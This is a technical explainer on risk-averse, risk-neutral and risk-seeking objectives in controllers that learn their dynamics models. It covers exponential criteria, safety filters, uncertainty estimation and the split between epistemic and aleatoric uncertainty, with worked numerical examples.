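# Risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking exploration in controllers that learn

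## How a controller's actions decide what it learns

A controller is a program that steers a physical system by choosing its inputs, such as the torques in the joints of a robot arm, the heating in a building or the thrust of a spacecraft. To choose well, it needs a model of the system, which is a rule for predicting what an input will do. Engineers usually derive that model from the laws of physics, but such models have gaps. For example, a robot's model may lack the mass of an unfamiliar load it picks up, or an equation for how a person working beside it will step aside. In the overlapping fields of adaptive control and model-based reinforcement learning, the controller therefore learns its model from measurements while it runs.

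Those measurements come from the controller's own actions. Exploration means choosing actions at least partly for the data they will yield, and a controller's attitude to risk affects how much it explores. Between two options with the same expected cost, a risk-averse controller prefers the less uncertain one, a risk-seeking controller prefers the more uncertain one, and a risk-neutral controller is indifferent.

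### The learning loop

The state of a system, x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the positions and velocities of an arm's joints. The action, u, is the input that the controller applies. The cost is a number that scores states and actions, and lower is better. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a dynamics model is the controller's learned rule for predicting the next state from the current state and action. *Curious iLQR* (Bechtle, Lin and colleagues, 2019) writes the policy as u = π(x) and the dynamics model as next x = f(x, u), and looks for the policy with the lowest cost under the learned f because the true dynamics are not available. Some controllers do not store an explicit policy. In model predictive control, the controller plans a sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first, and plans again from the resulting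 state.

In Bechtle and colleagues' scheme, a robot first moves its arm at random ("motor babbling") and fits a model to the resulting data. It then computes the policy that looks best under that model, runs it on the real arm, and refits the model to all the data collected so far. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) repeat the same cycle at every time step. The robot chooses its action based on its current estimate of how a nearby person moves, then uses the person's next movement to revise that estimate.

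The policy produces the data, the data change the model, and the model changes the next policy. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with ordinary statistical learning, where the data do not depend on what the learner does with its results. The model also determines which actions the controller can show to be safe. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, give the example of a robot that has grasped a new payload in space. At first the robot may be too uncertain about the payload to show that any route to the destination is safe, so it has to gather data before it can carry the payload there.

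The designer chooses how the policy handles uncertainty. The policy can ignore it and act as if the current estimate were exact (certainty equivalence), take weaker actions because of it (caution), or change its actions in order to learn (probing).

### Three ways to learn a model and its uncertainty

All of these designs except the first need a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data can reduce, as well as a prediction. Three kinds of model provide such a measure.

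The oldest of these methods is recursive least squares, which fits a model that is linear in its unknown parameters. At each step the algorithm compares the predicted measurement with the actual one and shifts the parameters in proportion to the error. It also keeps a covariance matrix, P, which records how uncertain each combination of parameters still is. In the form used in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026), each step adds φφᵀ to the inverse of P, where φ is the vector of recent inputs and outputs, so the step adds information only in the direction of φ. If the system drifts, engineers add a forgetting factor, a number slightly below one that shrinks the weight of old data at every step. Parts of P may then grow without bound if old information fades and no new information replaces it, a known side effect that *SIFt-RLS*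 (2024) calls covariance windup.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random instead of describing it with a list of parameters. A kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. The usual kernel, s·exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2η), falls as the distance between the inputs z and z′ grows, and the width η sets how fast. The prediction at a new input z has mean kᵀ(K + W·I)⁻¹y and variance s − kᵀ(K + W·I)⁻¹k, where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k holds those between z and the recorded inputs, y holds the recorded outputs and W is the noise variance. Far from all data, k is close to zero, so the variance returns to s. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, credit the method with very good estimates from few data but name its poor scaling as a main obstacle,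 since K has a row and a column for every data point. The accuracy of its uncertainty estimates also depends on s, η and W, which users normally fit to data by an optimisation that can stop at a poor local solution. PILCO, the robot-learning method of *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), uses this kind of model because uncertainty is considerable early in learning.

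Neural networks cope better with large data sets and with abrupt dynamics, such as a foot striking the ground, but a single network estimates its own epistemic uncertainty poorly. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, note that a network can learn to output a variance along with its prediction, but that this variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. They therefore train an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random sample (drawn with replacement) of the recorded data. The variance that each network outputs covers the noise in the system itself. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful and diverge far from the data, so the size of the disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. This measure is approximate, and all five networks can still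 agree on a wrong prediction.

In the formulas for both recursive least squares and the Gaussian process, once the noise level and the kernel are fixed, the remaining uncertainty depends only on where the controller has taken its measurements, not on the values it measured. Earlier outputs do enter recursive least squares as part of φ, but there they only describe where the system was when the controller took the next measurement.

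### A system with one unknown number

The smallest system that shows the effect has a single unknown:

next state = x + b·u + w

Here w is random noise with mean zero and variance W. The controller does not know b, which determines how strongly the action moves the state. Its estimate of b is a Gaussian distribution with mean b̂ and variance P. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) uses almost the same system as a toy problem.

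After one step the controller can subtract the old state from the new one and obtain y = b·u + w. Before the step, the logarithm of the density of b was −(b − b̂)²/2P, apart from a constant. For a given b, the logarithm of the density of y is −(y − b·u)²/2W. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, which means adding the logarithms. The sum is again quadratic in b, so the new distribution is again Gaussian, and b² appears in it with the coefficient −½(1/P + u²/W). In a Gaussian with variance P_new that coefficient is −½(1/P_new). Hence

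1/P_new = 1/P + u²/W

The mean moves at the same time, by P·u/(u²P + W) times the prediction error y − b̂·u.

When P = W = 1, choosing u = 0 leaves the variance at 1 because the measurement is then only noise. With u = 1 the variance falls to one half, and with u = 2 to one fifth. With u = 0.1 it falls only to 0.99. Since the information grows with the square of the action, it takes a hundred such steps to match a single step with u = 1. The sign of u makes no difference. The variance update also doesn't depend on y, so the controller can calculate how much an action would reduce the variance before taking it. This makes it possible to plan exploration.

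With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the first term becomes 0.95/P. If the controller then holds u = 0 for a hundred steps, the variance grows to about 169 times its initial value, which is the simplest form of windup.

### Runtime error and held-out error

A learned model can be judged by its prediction error on the trajectory the controller is following (runtime error) or on trajectories that were not used for learning (held-out error). Pandya and Liu measure held-out error by freezing the robot's model of the person and testing its one-step predictions on new runs from other starting points, in which the robot simply heads for its goal.

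Runtime error and test error can differ widely, as the scalar system shows. For an action u, the expected squared prediction error is (b − b̂)²u² + W. Suppose the true b is 3, the estimate is 0 and the noise variance is 1. A controller that keeps u at zero has a runtime error of 1, the lowest any model could reach, but the same model has an error of 10 when tested on runs with u = 1. Runtime error can also be the higher of the two. A controller that starts with u = 2 has an expected squared error of 37 on its first step, but that step does far more to improve its estimate of b. A low runtime error may therefore mean either that the model is right or that the controller has chosen only actions for which a wrong model still predicts well.

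Oveissi and Goel demonstrate this on a larger system, with six unknown parameters and no noise. Recursive least squares drives the one-step prediction error to zero on any input sequence, but the parameter estimates need not converge to the true values. Convergence requires persistently exciting inputs, which provide information about every direction in parameter space over every window of some fixed length. In their simulation, the input is a sum of two sine waves. In steady state, each frequency can determine at most two directions, so two frequencies determine at most four of the six, and the parameter error never vanishes. Adding random noise to the sine waves solves the problem but disturbs the system.

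With nonlinear systems, what the controller learns also depends on which states it has visited. Ross and Bagnell describe a helicopter model that fits data from flights close to a desired path, such as those of an expert pilot. The policy that looks best under this model leaves the path and enters regions where the model is poor. Their bound on the resulting loss of performance contains the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data-gathering policy did, and this ratio can be arbitrarily large. The optimiser can also steer the policy into poorly modelled regions, because it searches for low predicted cost and the model may badly underestimate the cost where data are few. Bechtle and colleagues call the resulting damage model bias.

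Held-out error therefore depends on the test trajectories. The helicopter model would have looked excellent on a test set that resembled its training flights.

### Safe sets, safety filters and conservatism

For a robot near people, a poor prediction can mean a collision. Engineers therefore impose constraints, such as a minimum distance, but checking them one step at a time is not enough. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car travelling at full speed ten metres from a wall. The safe set consists of the states, or of the actions in a given state, from which the controller can show that its constraints will hold. A common way to show this is to find an escape. In the methods compared in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the controller checks that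 a backup manoeuvre such as braking would keep the system within its constraints and bring it to a region where it can remain.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine. It passes any action in the safe set and replaces any other with the nearest safe one. Some of the designs that Kim and colleagues compare switch to the backup manoeuvre instead. The filter is also part of the learning loop, because the machine carries out the filtered action and the data come from that action.

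When the model is uncertain, the filter needs a margin. Pandya and Liu keep the robot safe against all movements of the person within three standard deviations of the prediction. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires each policy to be safe under every model that is still consistent with the data. In the scalar system, take x = 0, b̂ = 1 and W = 1, and require the next state to stay below 5 with a margin of three standard deviations, so that u + 3√(u²P + 1) ≤ 5. The largest allowed action is about 0.92 when P = 1. It rises to 1.14 if P falls to 0.5 and b̂ stays at 1, and it would be 2 if b were known exactly.

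Conservatism is the extent to which the safe set excludes actions that are truly safe. If b really is 1, the actions between 0.92 and 2 are safe by the same standard, and the controller excludes them only because it lacks data. Conservatism can also have other causes. Kim and colleagues show that, even with a perfect model, a filter that judges safety by its backup manoeuvre may override a policy that would have remained safe by itself. The opposite error, treating unsafe actions as safe, is more dangerous. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that a learned simulator can produce spurious transitions for state-action combinations that its data barely cover, making a policy trained in it seem safer than it is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) guards against this with an ensemble, whose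 disagreement marks the combinations that the filter should avoid.

None of this determines which attitude to risk the policy should have. In the exponential cost criterion, a standard formulation, a single number σ sets that attitude, and an engineer can change σ without changing the machine, the learning rule or the filter. How does changing only the attitude to risk affect this loop?

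## What makes an objective risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking

Suppose a controller can choose between an action with a sure cost of 10 and an action that costs 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both have an expected cost of 10, so a controller that minimises expected cost is indifferent between them. To give it a preference, the designer needs an objective that converts a random cost J into the sure cost that the controller should treat as equally bad. Whenever J is uncertain, a risk-averse objective gives a sure cost above the expected cost, and a risk-seeking objective gives one below it. A risk-neutral objective always gives the expected cost itself.

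### The exponential criterion

The exponential criterion covers all three cases with one formula:

(1/σ)·log E[exp(σJ)]

Here E is the average over the possible outcomes and σ is the risk parameter. With σ = 0.1, the gamble's two outcomes become exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Their average is 4.19, and ten times the logarithm of that is about 14.3, so the controller takes the sure cost of 10 and would accept even a sure cost of 14 to avoid the gamble. With σ = −0.1, the gamble is equivalent to a sure cost of about 5.7, so the controller gambles, and would still gamble if the sure cost were only 6.

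Expanding the exponential and the logarithm in powers of σ shows where the difference comes from. Bechtle and colleagues use the result in this form:

mean + (σ/2)·variance + (σ²/6)·(third central moment) + …

A positive σ adds the variance to the cost and a negative σ subtracts it. As σ approaches zero, only the mean remains, so σ = 0 stands for the risk-neutral objective even though the original formula would divide by zero.

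The gamble has a variance of 100, so the first two terms give 15 and 5 instead of 14.3 and 5.7. At σ = 0.01, the approximation and the exact value are both 10.5. At σ = 1, the exact value is 19.3 but the approximation is 60, three times the most that the gamble can cost. In their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) wrote that they had seen no paper that formally quantifies this error for an autonomous system. In their own earlier experiments, a more risk-averse parameter did not always reduce the variance. We can therefore safely read σ as a weight on variance only when σ times the spread of the cost is small.

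The value of σ also means little without the cost function. If an engineer records the same costs in units ten times as large, the gamble becomes 0 or 2. With σ still at 0.1, the gamble is worth 1.05 instead of 1.43, and the controller is almost risk-neutral.

Adding a fixed cost c to J multiplies exp(σJ) by exp(σc), which raises the criterion by exactly c. Costs the controller has already incurred therefore don't change how it ranks its remaining options, and it can plan backwards from the last step using only the current state.

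### An opponent in place of the noise

Wang and Chapman date the first solution in English to 1972, for systems with finitely many states. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the standard setting of control theory. A single step is enough to show what he found. Take the scalar system from the previous section with b known to be 1, so that the next state is x + u + w, and let the cost be u² plus the square of the next state. Only the noise w, with variance W, is uncertain. Apart from a term that does not depend on u, the exponential criterion is then

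u² + (x + u)²/(1 − 2σW)

and the best action is u = −x/(2 − 2σW). At σ = 0 this is −x/2, whatever the noise level. An engineer with a risk-neutral objective can thus design the controller as if there were no noise, which is the principle of certainty equivalence applied to noise. For any other σ the best action depends on W, and Jacobson concluded that the principle fails.

With W = 1, the action is −0.67x for the risk-averse controller (σ = 0.25) and −0.4x for the risk-seeking one (σ = −0.25). The risk-averse controller acts more strongly in this example because noise has less effect on a squared cost when the state is near zero. It makes a larger correction to bring the state there, despite the higher control cost.

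Jacobson also showed that the same controllers solve a game without randomness, which is noncooperative for a risk-averse controller and cooperative for a risk-seeking one. For Gaussian noise, quadratic costs and positive σ, averaging over w gives the same best action as letting an opponent choose w to maximise J − w²/(2σW). The last term penalises unlikely disturbances, and a larger σ weakens the penalty. At σ = 0.25 and W = 1, the opponent's best choice is w = x + u, which doubles the next state. When σ is negative, the opponent is replaced by a partner who chooses w to minimise J + w²/(2|σ|W). At σ = −0.25, this partner removes a third of the deviation.

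Whittle (1981) extended Jacobson's work in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*. His solution estimates the state from noisy measurements with a version of the Kalman filter, the standard method for doing so. A modified form of certainty equivalence holds again, in which the controller plans for the disturbances that the opponent or partner would choose instead of for zero noise. *iRiSC* (2021) extends this approach to nonlinear systems with imperfect observations, where a single backward recursion no longer gives the optimal control.

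For gambles that are not Gaussian, the game has a counterpart in which the opponent changes the probabilities. In the gamble between 0 and 20, suppose the opponent can replace the equal probabilities p with other probabilities q, subject to a penalty of 1/σ times the relative entropy, the average of log(q/p) under q. At σ = 0.1, the opponent does best by raising the probability of 20 from 0.5 to 0.88. The expected cost is then 17.6 and the penalty is 3.3, and their difference is the 14.3 found above. At σ = −0.1, a partner lowers the probability to 0.12. A risk-averse objective can therefore also represent distrust of the model's probabilities. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture in economics, treats risk sensitivity and robustness to a wrong model as two interpretations of the same decision rules.

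### When σ is too large

In the one-step problem, the opponent's penalty per unit of w² is 1/(2σW). Once σ reaches 1/(2W), the penalty no longer exceeds the cost that w² adds, and the opponent can drive the cost up without limit. In the original problem, exp(σJ) then grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density falls, so the average of exp(σJ) is infinite for every action and the criterion can't rank the actions. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the corresponding condition for longer horizons, where the objective is undefined when 1/(σW) is smaller than the largest curvature of the cost as a function of the noise.

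Control theorists call this neurotic breakdown. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* describe it as the point where a decision-maker's apprehension outweighs any reassurance from the known statistics. The opposite extreme, which *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls euphoric breakdown, occurs when the objective falls to minus infinity. This can happen only if costs can become arbitrarily negative. If costs are never below zero, exp(σJ) stays between 0 and 1 for a negative σ, so a risk-seeking controller with an ordinary quadratic cost cannot break down this way.

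The exponential controller's performance can deteriorate before its parameter reaches the limit. In an experiment with a robot in gusts of wind, *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) compares it with a risk-neutral controller and one that handles risk through a separate constraint. For parameters below 0.006, the exponential controller kept the state closer to its target than the risk-neutral one but used more control effort. At 0.01, close to breakdown, its state and effort penalties both became excessive. The controller with the separate constraint behaved well at every setting, and in one comparison it matched the exponential controller's state penalties with less effort.

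### Other ways to score a random cost

Wang and Chapman say the exponential criterion is the most common risk objective in research on autonomous systems. Designers also use several other objectives, which can rank the same actions differently.

The mean-variance objective is the mean plus λ times the variance. With λ = σ/2 it equals the first two terms of the expansion above, but it drops the rest. At λ = 0.15 the gamble between 0 and 20 scores 25, so a controller would choose a certain cost of 24 over a gamble whose cost never exceeds 20. The exponential criterion rules this out because its value always lies between the lowest and the highest possible cost.

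Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α makes it more risk-averse. No value of α makes it risk-seeking. Unlike σ, α can be read directly as a share of cases. CVaR also scales with cost, so doubling every cost doubles the CVaR.

A worst-case objective uses only the highest cost that any disturbance within given bounds can cause. It ignores probabilities, but it needs the bounds. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a quadratic cost has no worst case under it. The exponential criterion approaches the worst case as σ grows, provided the cost has an upper limit.

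A second gamble, which costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, has the same mean but separates these objectives further. The table uses α = 0.7, at which CVaR agrees with the exponential criterion on the first gamble.

| Objective | Even chance of 0 or 20 | One chance in ten of 100, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential, σ = 0.1 | 14.3 | 77.0 |
| Exponential, σ = −0.1 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
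| Mean-variance, λ = 0.05 | 15 | 55 |
| CVaR, α = 0.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Worst case | 20 | 100 |

CVaR rates the two gambles equally because the worst 70 per cent of cases include every bad outcome in both. The exponential criterion gives so much weight to the rare cost of 100 that its value is close to the worst-case cost. Two designers could therefore both call their controllers risk-averse and still disagree about which of these gambles is acceptable.

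The choice of objective also affects computing time. Planning with CVaR or mean-variance generally requires the controller to keep track of more than the current state. In Wang and Chapman's earlier simulations of a stormwater system, the exponential criterion took 10 minutes on 30 processor cores and CVaR took 136 hours, although they had not written the code for speed.

### Papers that reverse the sign

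Much of reinforcement learning maximises reward instead of minimising cost, which reverses the sign of the risk parameter. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) maximises (1/β)·log E[exp(βR)], where R is the total reward. Since reward is negative cost, β equals −σ, and a positive β is risk-seeking.

Papers about costs also use different sign conventions. In *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012), a positive parameter means risk aversion, as it does here. Whittle measures risk aversion by −θ, Wang and Chapman's θ equals −2σ, and *iRiSC* puts a minus sign inside the exponential. Whatever the convention, the expansion shows whether an objective is risk-averse, which it is if more variance makes its value worse.

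### Learning with exponentials

Exponentials of long sums quickly exceed what a computer can store. A total of 100 with a parameter of 1 gives exp(100), about 3·10⁴³, which is larger than the maximum of about 3·10³⁸ in the common 32-bit format. With the opposite sign, the result is almost zero. If the probabilities are known, a program can avoid the problem by factoring out the largest exponential before adding the terms.

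The logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, which is a further difficulty for algorithms that learn from samples. With one sample of the gamble, the estimate (1/σ)·log exp(σJ) is just J. These estimates average 10 whatever σ is, so the attitude to risk disappears. Some algorithms therefore learn the average of exp(σJ), which can be estimated from samples without bias, and then take the logarithm.

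Granados and Pacheco tested this approach on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, with β at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The network's estimates and gradients were almost zero for negative β and, for positive β, orders of magnitude larger than those of a standard risk-neutral algorithm. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy. In their own method, the network outputs the logarithm, x, of the exponential value. If y is the logarithm of the training target, the gradient contains the factor exp(x)·(exp(x) − exp(y)). They rewrite this as exp(x + max(x, y)) times a number between −1 and 1, subtract a constant from the exponent to keep it small, and clip what remains. With this method, all four settings led to optimal policies. CartPole's dynamics have no randomness, so this result concerns stability, not attitude to risk. They also report that the method reliably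 learned risk-sensitive policies in risky versions of simulated movement tasks.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use the exponential to keep a system inside a set of safe states. Their per-step quantity is the logarithm of the probability that the next state is safe. The exponential of the sum of these logarithms is the product of the probabilities, so the criterion measures the probability of staying safe throughout. Over a long run, this probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, which is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to safe states. The algorithm estimates this eigenvalue and its eigenvector because the transition probabilities are not known in advance. It therefore also avoids storing the exponential of a long sum.

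Their objective shows how much the label depends on the quantity inside the exponential. When the reward is a log-probability, the objective has a positive β and is formally risk-seeking. But maximising the probability of staying safe is also risk-neutral, as Wang and Chapman point out for probabilities in general, because a probability is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

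### Three meanings of "risk"

So far, risk has meant spread in the cost of the task. It can also mean the chance of mispredicting the next state, and an action that lowers one of these risks can raise the other. Suppose a robot has to set a cup down on a table. It can slide the cup towards the middle, where the cup may stop anywhere within half a metre, at a cost of 10 wherever it stops. Or it can place the cup at the edge with an error of at most a centimetre, and the cup is then equally likely to stay (cost 0) or fall (cost 20). With σ = 0.1 the robot slides the cup, which avoids spread in the cost but makes the next state harder to predict. With σ = −0.1 it places the cup at the edge. The two meanings coincide only if uncertainty about the state carries over into the cost, as Bechtle and colleagues intend when they feed the variance of a learned model's predictions into the exponential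 criterion.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses "risk" in a third sense, to mean overconfidence in what a robot infers. The robot learns a person's goal from demonstrations. To interpret a demonstration, it must assume what else the person could have done, called the person's choice set. In the paper's example, someone with limited control of a robot arm tries to carry coffee upright and spills most of it.

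Suppose the person spills 75 per cent of the coffee, and the robot initially considers two goals equally likely: keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it. Suppose also that the person picks each available option with probability proportional to exp(5r), where r is the fraction of coffee that ends up where the goal requires. If the person's only alternative was to spill everything, a robot that knows this becomes 78 per cent sure that the goal was to keep the coffee in the cup. A robot that assumes the person could also have spilled 0, 25 or 50 per cent becomes 92 per cent sure that the goal was to spill it. A robot that assumes the person had no alternative still considers the two goals equally likely.

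Jonnavittula and Losey measure confidence by entropy, which is 0 bits for certainty and 1 bit for an even split between two goals. They define risk as the difference between the robot's entropy and that of an ideal learner that knows the choice set. In the example, the ideal learner's entropy is 0.77 bits. A robot that overestimates the person's abilities has an entropy of 0.39 bits and is "risk-seeking", while one that underestimates them has an entropy of 1 bit and is "risk-averse". They prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, the worst result of overestimating is that the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal, and the worst result of underestimating is that it learns nothing.

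A robot can be risk-seeking in this respect and still be averse to spread in its costs, because a positive σ penalises only the uncertainty in the robot's belief. Suppose acting on the wrong goal costs 20, acting on the right one costs nothing, and σ = 0.1. Under the overconfident belief, spilling the coffee scores about 4 and keeping it upright about 19, so the risk-averse robot spills it. Under the ideal learner's belief, spilling scores about 18 and keeping the cup upright about 9, so the same robot keeps it upright.

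## Risk from noise and risk from ignorance

The exponential criterion depends on the spread of the cost, whatever causes it, but the cause matters for a controller that is still learning. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the system itself, such as gusts of wind. The controller can learn from an action whose result is uncertain for lack of data, but it learns nothing by repeating an action whose result is uncertain only because of noise it already understands.

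A designer can choose separate attitudes to risk from noise and risk from ignorance. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes a common approach in which the controller considers a set of candidate models and chooses the policy with the best expected performance under the worst of them. This approach is averse to ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) but neutral towards noise, because the expectation under each candidate averages over the noise. Rigter considers it a natural choice when the controller will repeat its task many times, so that good and bad luck cancel out.

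### Two coins with the same expected cost

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply exponential functions to both kinds of uncertainty. Their controller holds a belief, which gives each candidate model μ a probability. They maximise reward. Written for costs instead, one of their objectives is equivalent to applying the exponential to every possible outcome:

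(1/σ)·log E_μ[E[exp(σJ) | μ]]

The inner average is over the noise under one model, and the outer average is over the models. Their other objective first averages the cost under each model and applies the exponential only to the result:

(1/σ)·log E_μ[exp(σ·E[J | μ])]

We can call these the per-outcome and per-model objectives. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis prefer the per-model objective for applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

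Suppose each of two coins determines a cost of 0 or 20. The controller knows that one coin is fair and that the other always lands the same way, but it doesn't know which way. It considers both possibilities equally likely.

| Objective | Fair coin | Fixed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| Per-outcome, σ = 0.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Per-outcome, σ = −0.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Per-model, σ = 0.1 | 10 | 14.3 |
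| Per-model, σ = −0.1 | 10 | 5.7 |

The fair coin has only one candidate model, with an expected cost of 10, so the per-model objective is 10 for any σ. The fixed coin has two candidate models, with costs of 0 and 20, and neither contains any noise. The fixed coin shows that the per-outcome objective also responds to uncertainty about which model is true, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis write that it is sensitive only to randomness within the models.

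The variance of the cost splits in the same way, into the average variance within the models plus the variance of the expected cost across models. These terms are 100 and 0 for the fair coin, and 0 and 100 for the fixed coin. For small σ, the per-outcome objective adds σ/2 times the total variance to the expected cost, while the per-model objective adds only σ/2 times the variance across models.

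The per-outcome scores are equal only for a single toss. If the controller tosses the same coin ten times, the fair coin's high and low costs partly average out, but the fixed coin's total is either 0 or 200. With σ = 0.1, the per-outcome objective is about 143 for the fair coin and 193 for the fixed one.

Now suppose the controller chooses at each of ten steps and can also choose a sure cost of 6. Choosing the sure cost every time gives a total of 60. The controller could instead test the fixed coin by tossing it once, then keep tossing it if the cost is 0 and otherwise take the sure cost for the remaining nine steps. The total is then 0 or 74 with equal probability, which averages 37, so a risk-neutral controller that plans ahead runs the test. For a risk-averse controller with σ = 0.1, this plan is equivalent to a sure cost of 67, which is more than 60, so the controller rejects it. With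 σ = 0.01 the plan is equivalent to a sure cost of 44, so the controller accepts it. The same test with the fair coin has no value for any of these controllers, because the result doesn't help to predict the next toss.

This calculation is easy for one coin but generally intractable. As Eriksson and Dimitrakakis explain, the controller would have to search over policies that adapt to whatever it observes, and the number of such policies grows exponentially with the length of the task. One of their two algorithms keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each candidate model and picks the action with the highest average utility across the models. They tested it on a small grid world in about 100 runs. Regret, the reward lost relative to the best risk-neutral policy, was higher for the more risk-seeking policies, which explored too much. The risk-averse and risk-neutral policies were almost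 identical, apart from a small difference in the number of falls.

Their other algorithm adjusts a neural-network policy using models sampled from the belief. In an option-pricing task, the policy with σ = 0.001 was too cautious, while those with σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral policy. This is the reverse of what the objective implies, since the policy should be closest to risk-neutral when σ is closest to zero. The sampling may be the cause, because the algorithm needs many models to represent the belief and each one takes a lot of computation to draw. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of σ.

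### The attraction of noise

A controller with σ = −0.1 and the per-outcome objective rates a toss of the fair coin at 5.7, so it prefers the toss to a sure cost of 6. Because no result changes that score, the controller can toss the fair coin forever, at an average cost of 10 instead of 6, without learning anything. Under the per-model objective, the same σ leads the controller to toss the fixed coin once. That toss reveals the coin's cost, and the controller then either keeps tossing the coin or takes the sure cost.

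The trap gets worse as learning proceeds. In the scalar system of the first section, the predicted variance of the next state is u²P + W, where P is the variance of the estimate and W is the noise variance. Data reduce P but leave W unchanged. If a controller earns a bonus for total variance, and W differs from place to place, the bonus depends increasingly on W alone as the controller learns the system, and the controller ends up returning to the noisiest place it can find.

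Rewarding only the epistemic part removes the trap, but a controller that seeks out epistemic uncertainty will still spend longer in noisy regions, because noise slows the fall in P. With P = W = 1, a single step with u = 1 halves P. With W = 9, the same step lowers P only to 0.9, and halving it takes nine such steps.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compared exploration based on noise with exploration based on epistemic uncertainty. The researchers combined a standard algorithm that learns the future reward of each action with four methods of estimating uncertainty, and trained it on three simulated tasks with five random seeds each. At every step, the agent drew a random value for each action and took the action with the highest value. The draws were based on estimated noise in one strategy and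 on estimated epistemic uncertainty in the other. Three of the four methods estimate both quantities, and all three needed significantly fewer samples to learn when the draws were based on epistemic uncertainty. Rewards were low and unstable when the draws were based on noise.

This supports the argument but is not a clean test of it. One of the three tasks was the noise-free CartPole, so any noise the network estimated there did not come from the system. The agents also had no explicit preference for high variance.

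### RAZER: averse to noise, attracted to ignorance

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) presents RAZER, a controller that combines opposite attitudes to risk. RAZER builds on PETS, the ensemble method of Chua and colleagues, which minimises expected cost. Both controllers plan by trying out action sequences in a learned model. In the simplest test environment, the planner samples 128 sequences of 30 actions, keeps the ten best, samples again around those, and after three rounds applies the first action of the best sequence.

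PETS predicts where a sequence of actions leads by simulating a number of particles. At each step, a network outputs a mean and a variance for a particle's next state, and the program draws the next state at random from a distribution with that mean and variance. RAZER estimates the noise by averaging the variances that the networks output for these particles.

The particles are less suitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty because noise scatters them even when all the networks agree. RAZER therefore also runs predictions without random draws, starting each step from the mean of the previous one. It then measures how much the networks' predicted means differ and adds how much their predicted variances differ. If all five networks have learned the same noise level, the difference in variances is zero, however large the noise is.

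The planner adds up four terms:

- the expected cost of the task;
- a penalty, which is a weight times the square root of the noise variance, summed over the planned steps;
- a bonus, which is another weight times the square root of the disagreement, summed in the same way and subtracted from the cost;
- a large safety penalty for every step at which the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold δ.

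With both weights at one half and spread measured in cost, such a score would be 15 for the fair coin and 5 for the fixed one. RAZER instead measures spread in the predicted state, so that the learned model remains useful when the task changes. Vlastelica and colleagues call this choice "perhaps the most questionable" for the noise penalty. It rests on the assumption that noisy states are hard to control, and it would also penalise noise that does not affect the cost.

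The safety term treats both kinds of uncertainty alike, because a collision does the same damage whether noise or ignorance caused it. At each step, the program fits a Gaussian to the particles and calculates how much of its probability lies in the forbidden region. The result depends on how accurate the ensemble and the Gaussian fit are, so it does not prove that the constraint will hold, unlike the safety filters described earlier.

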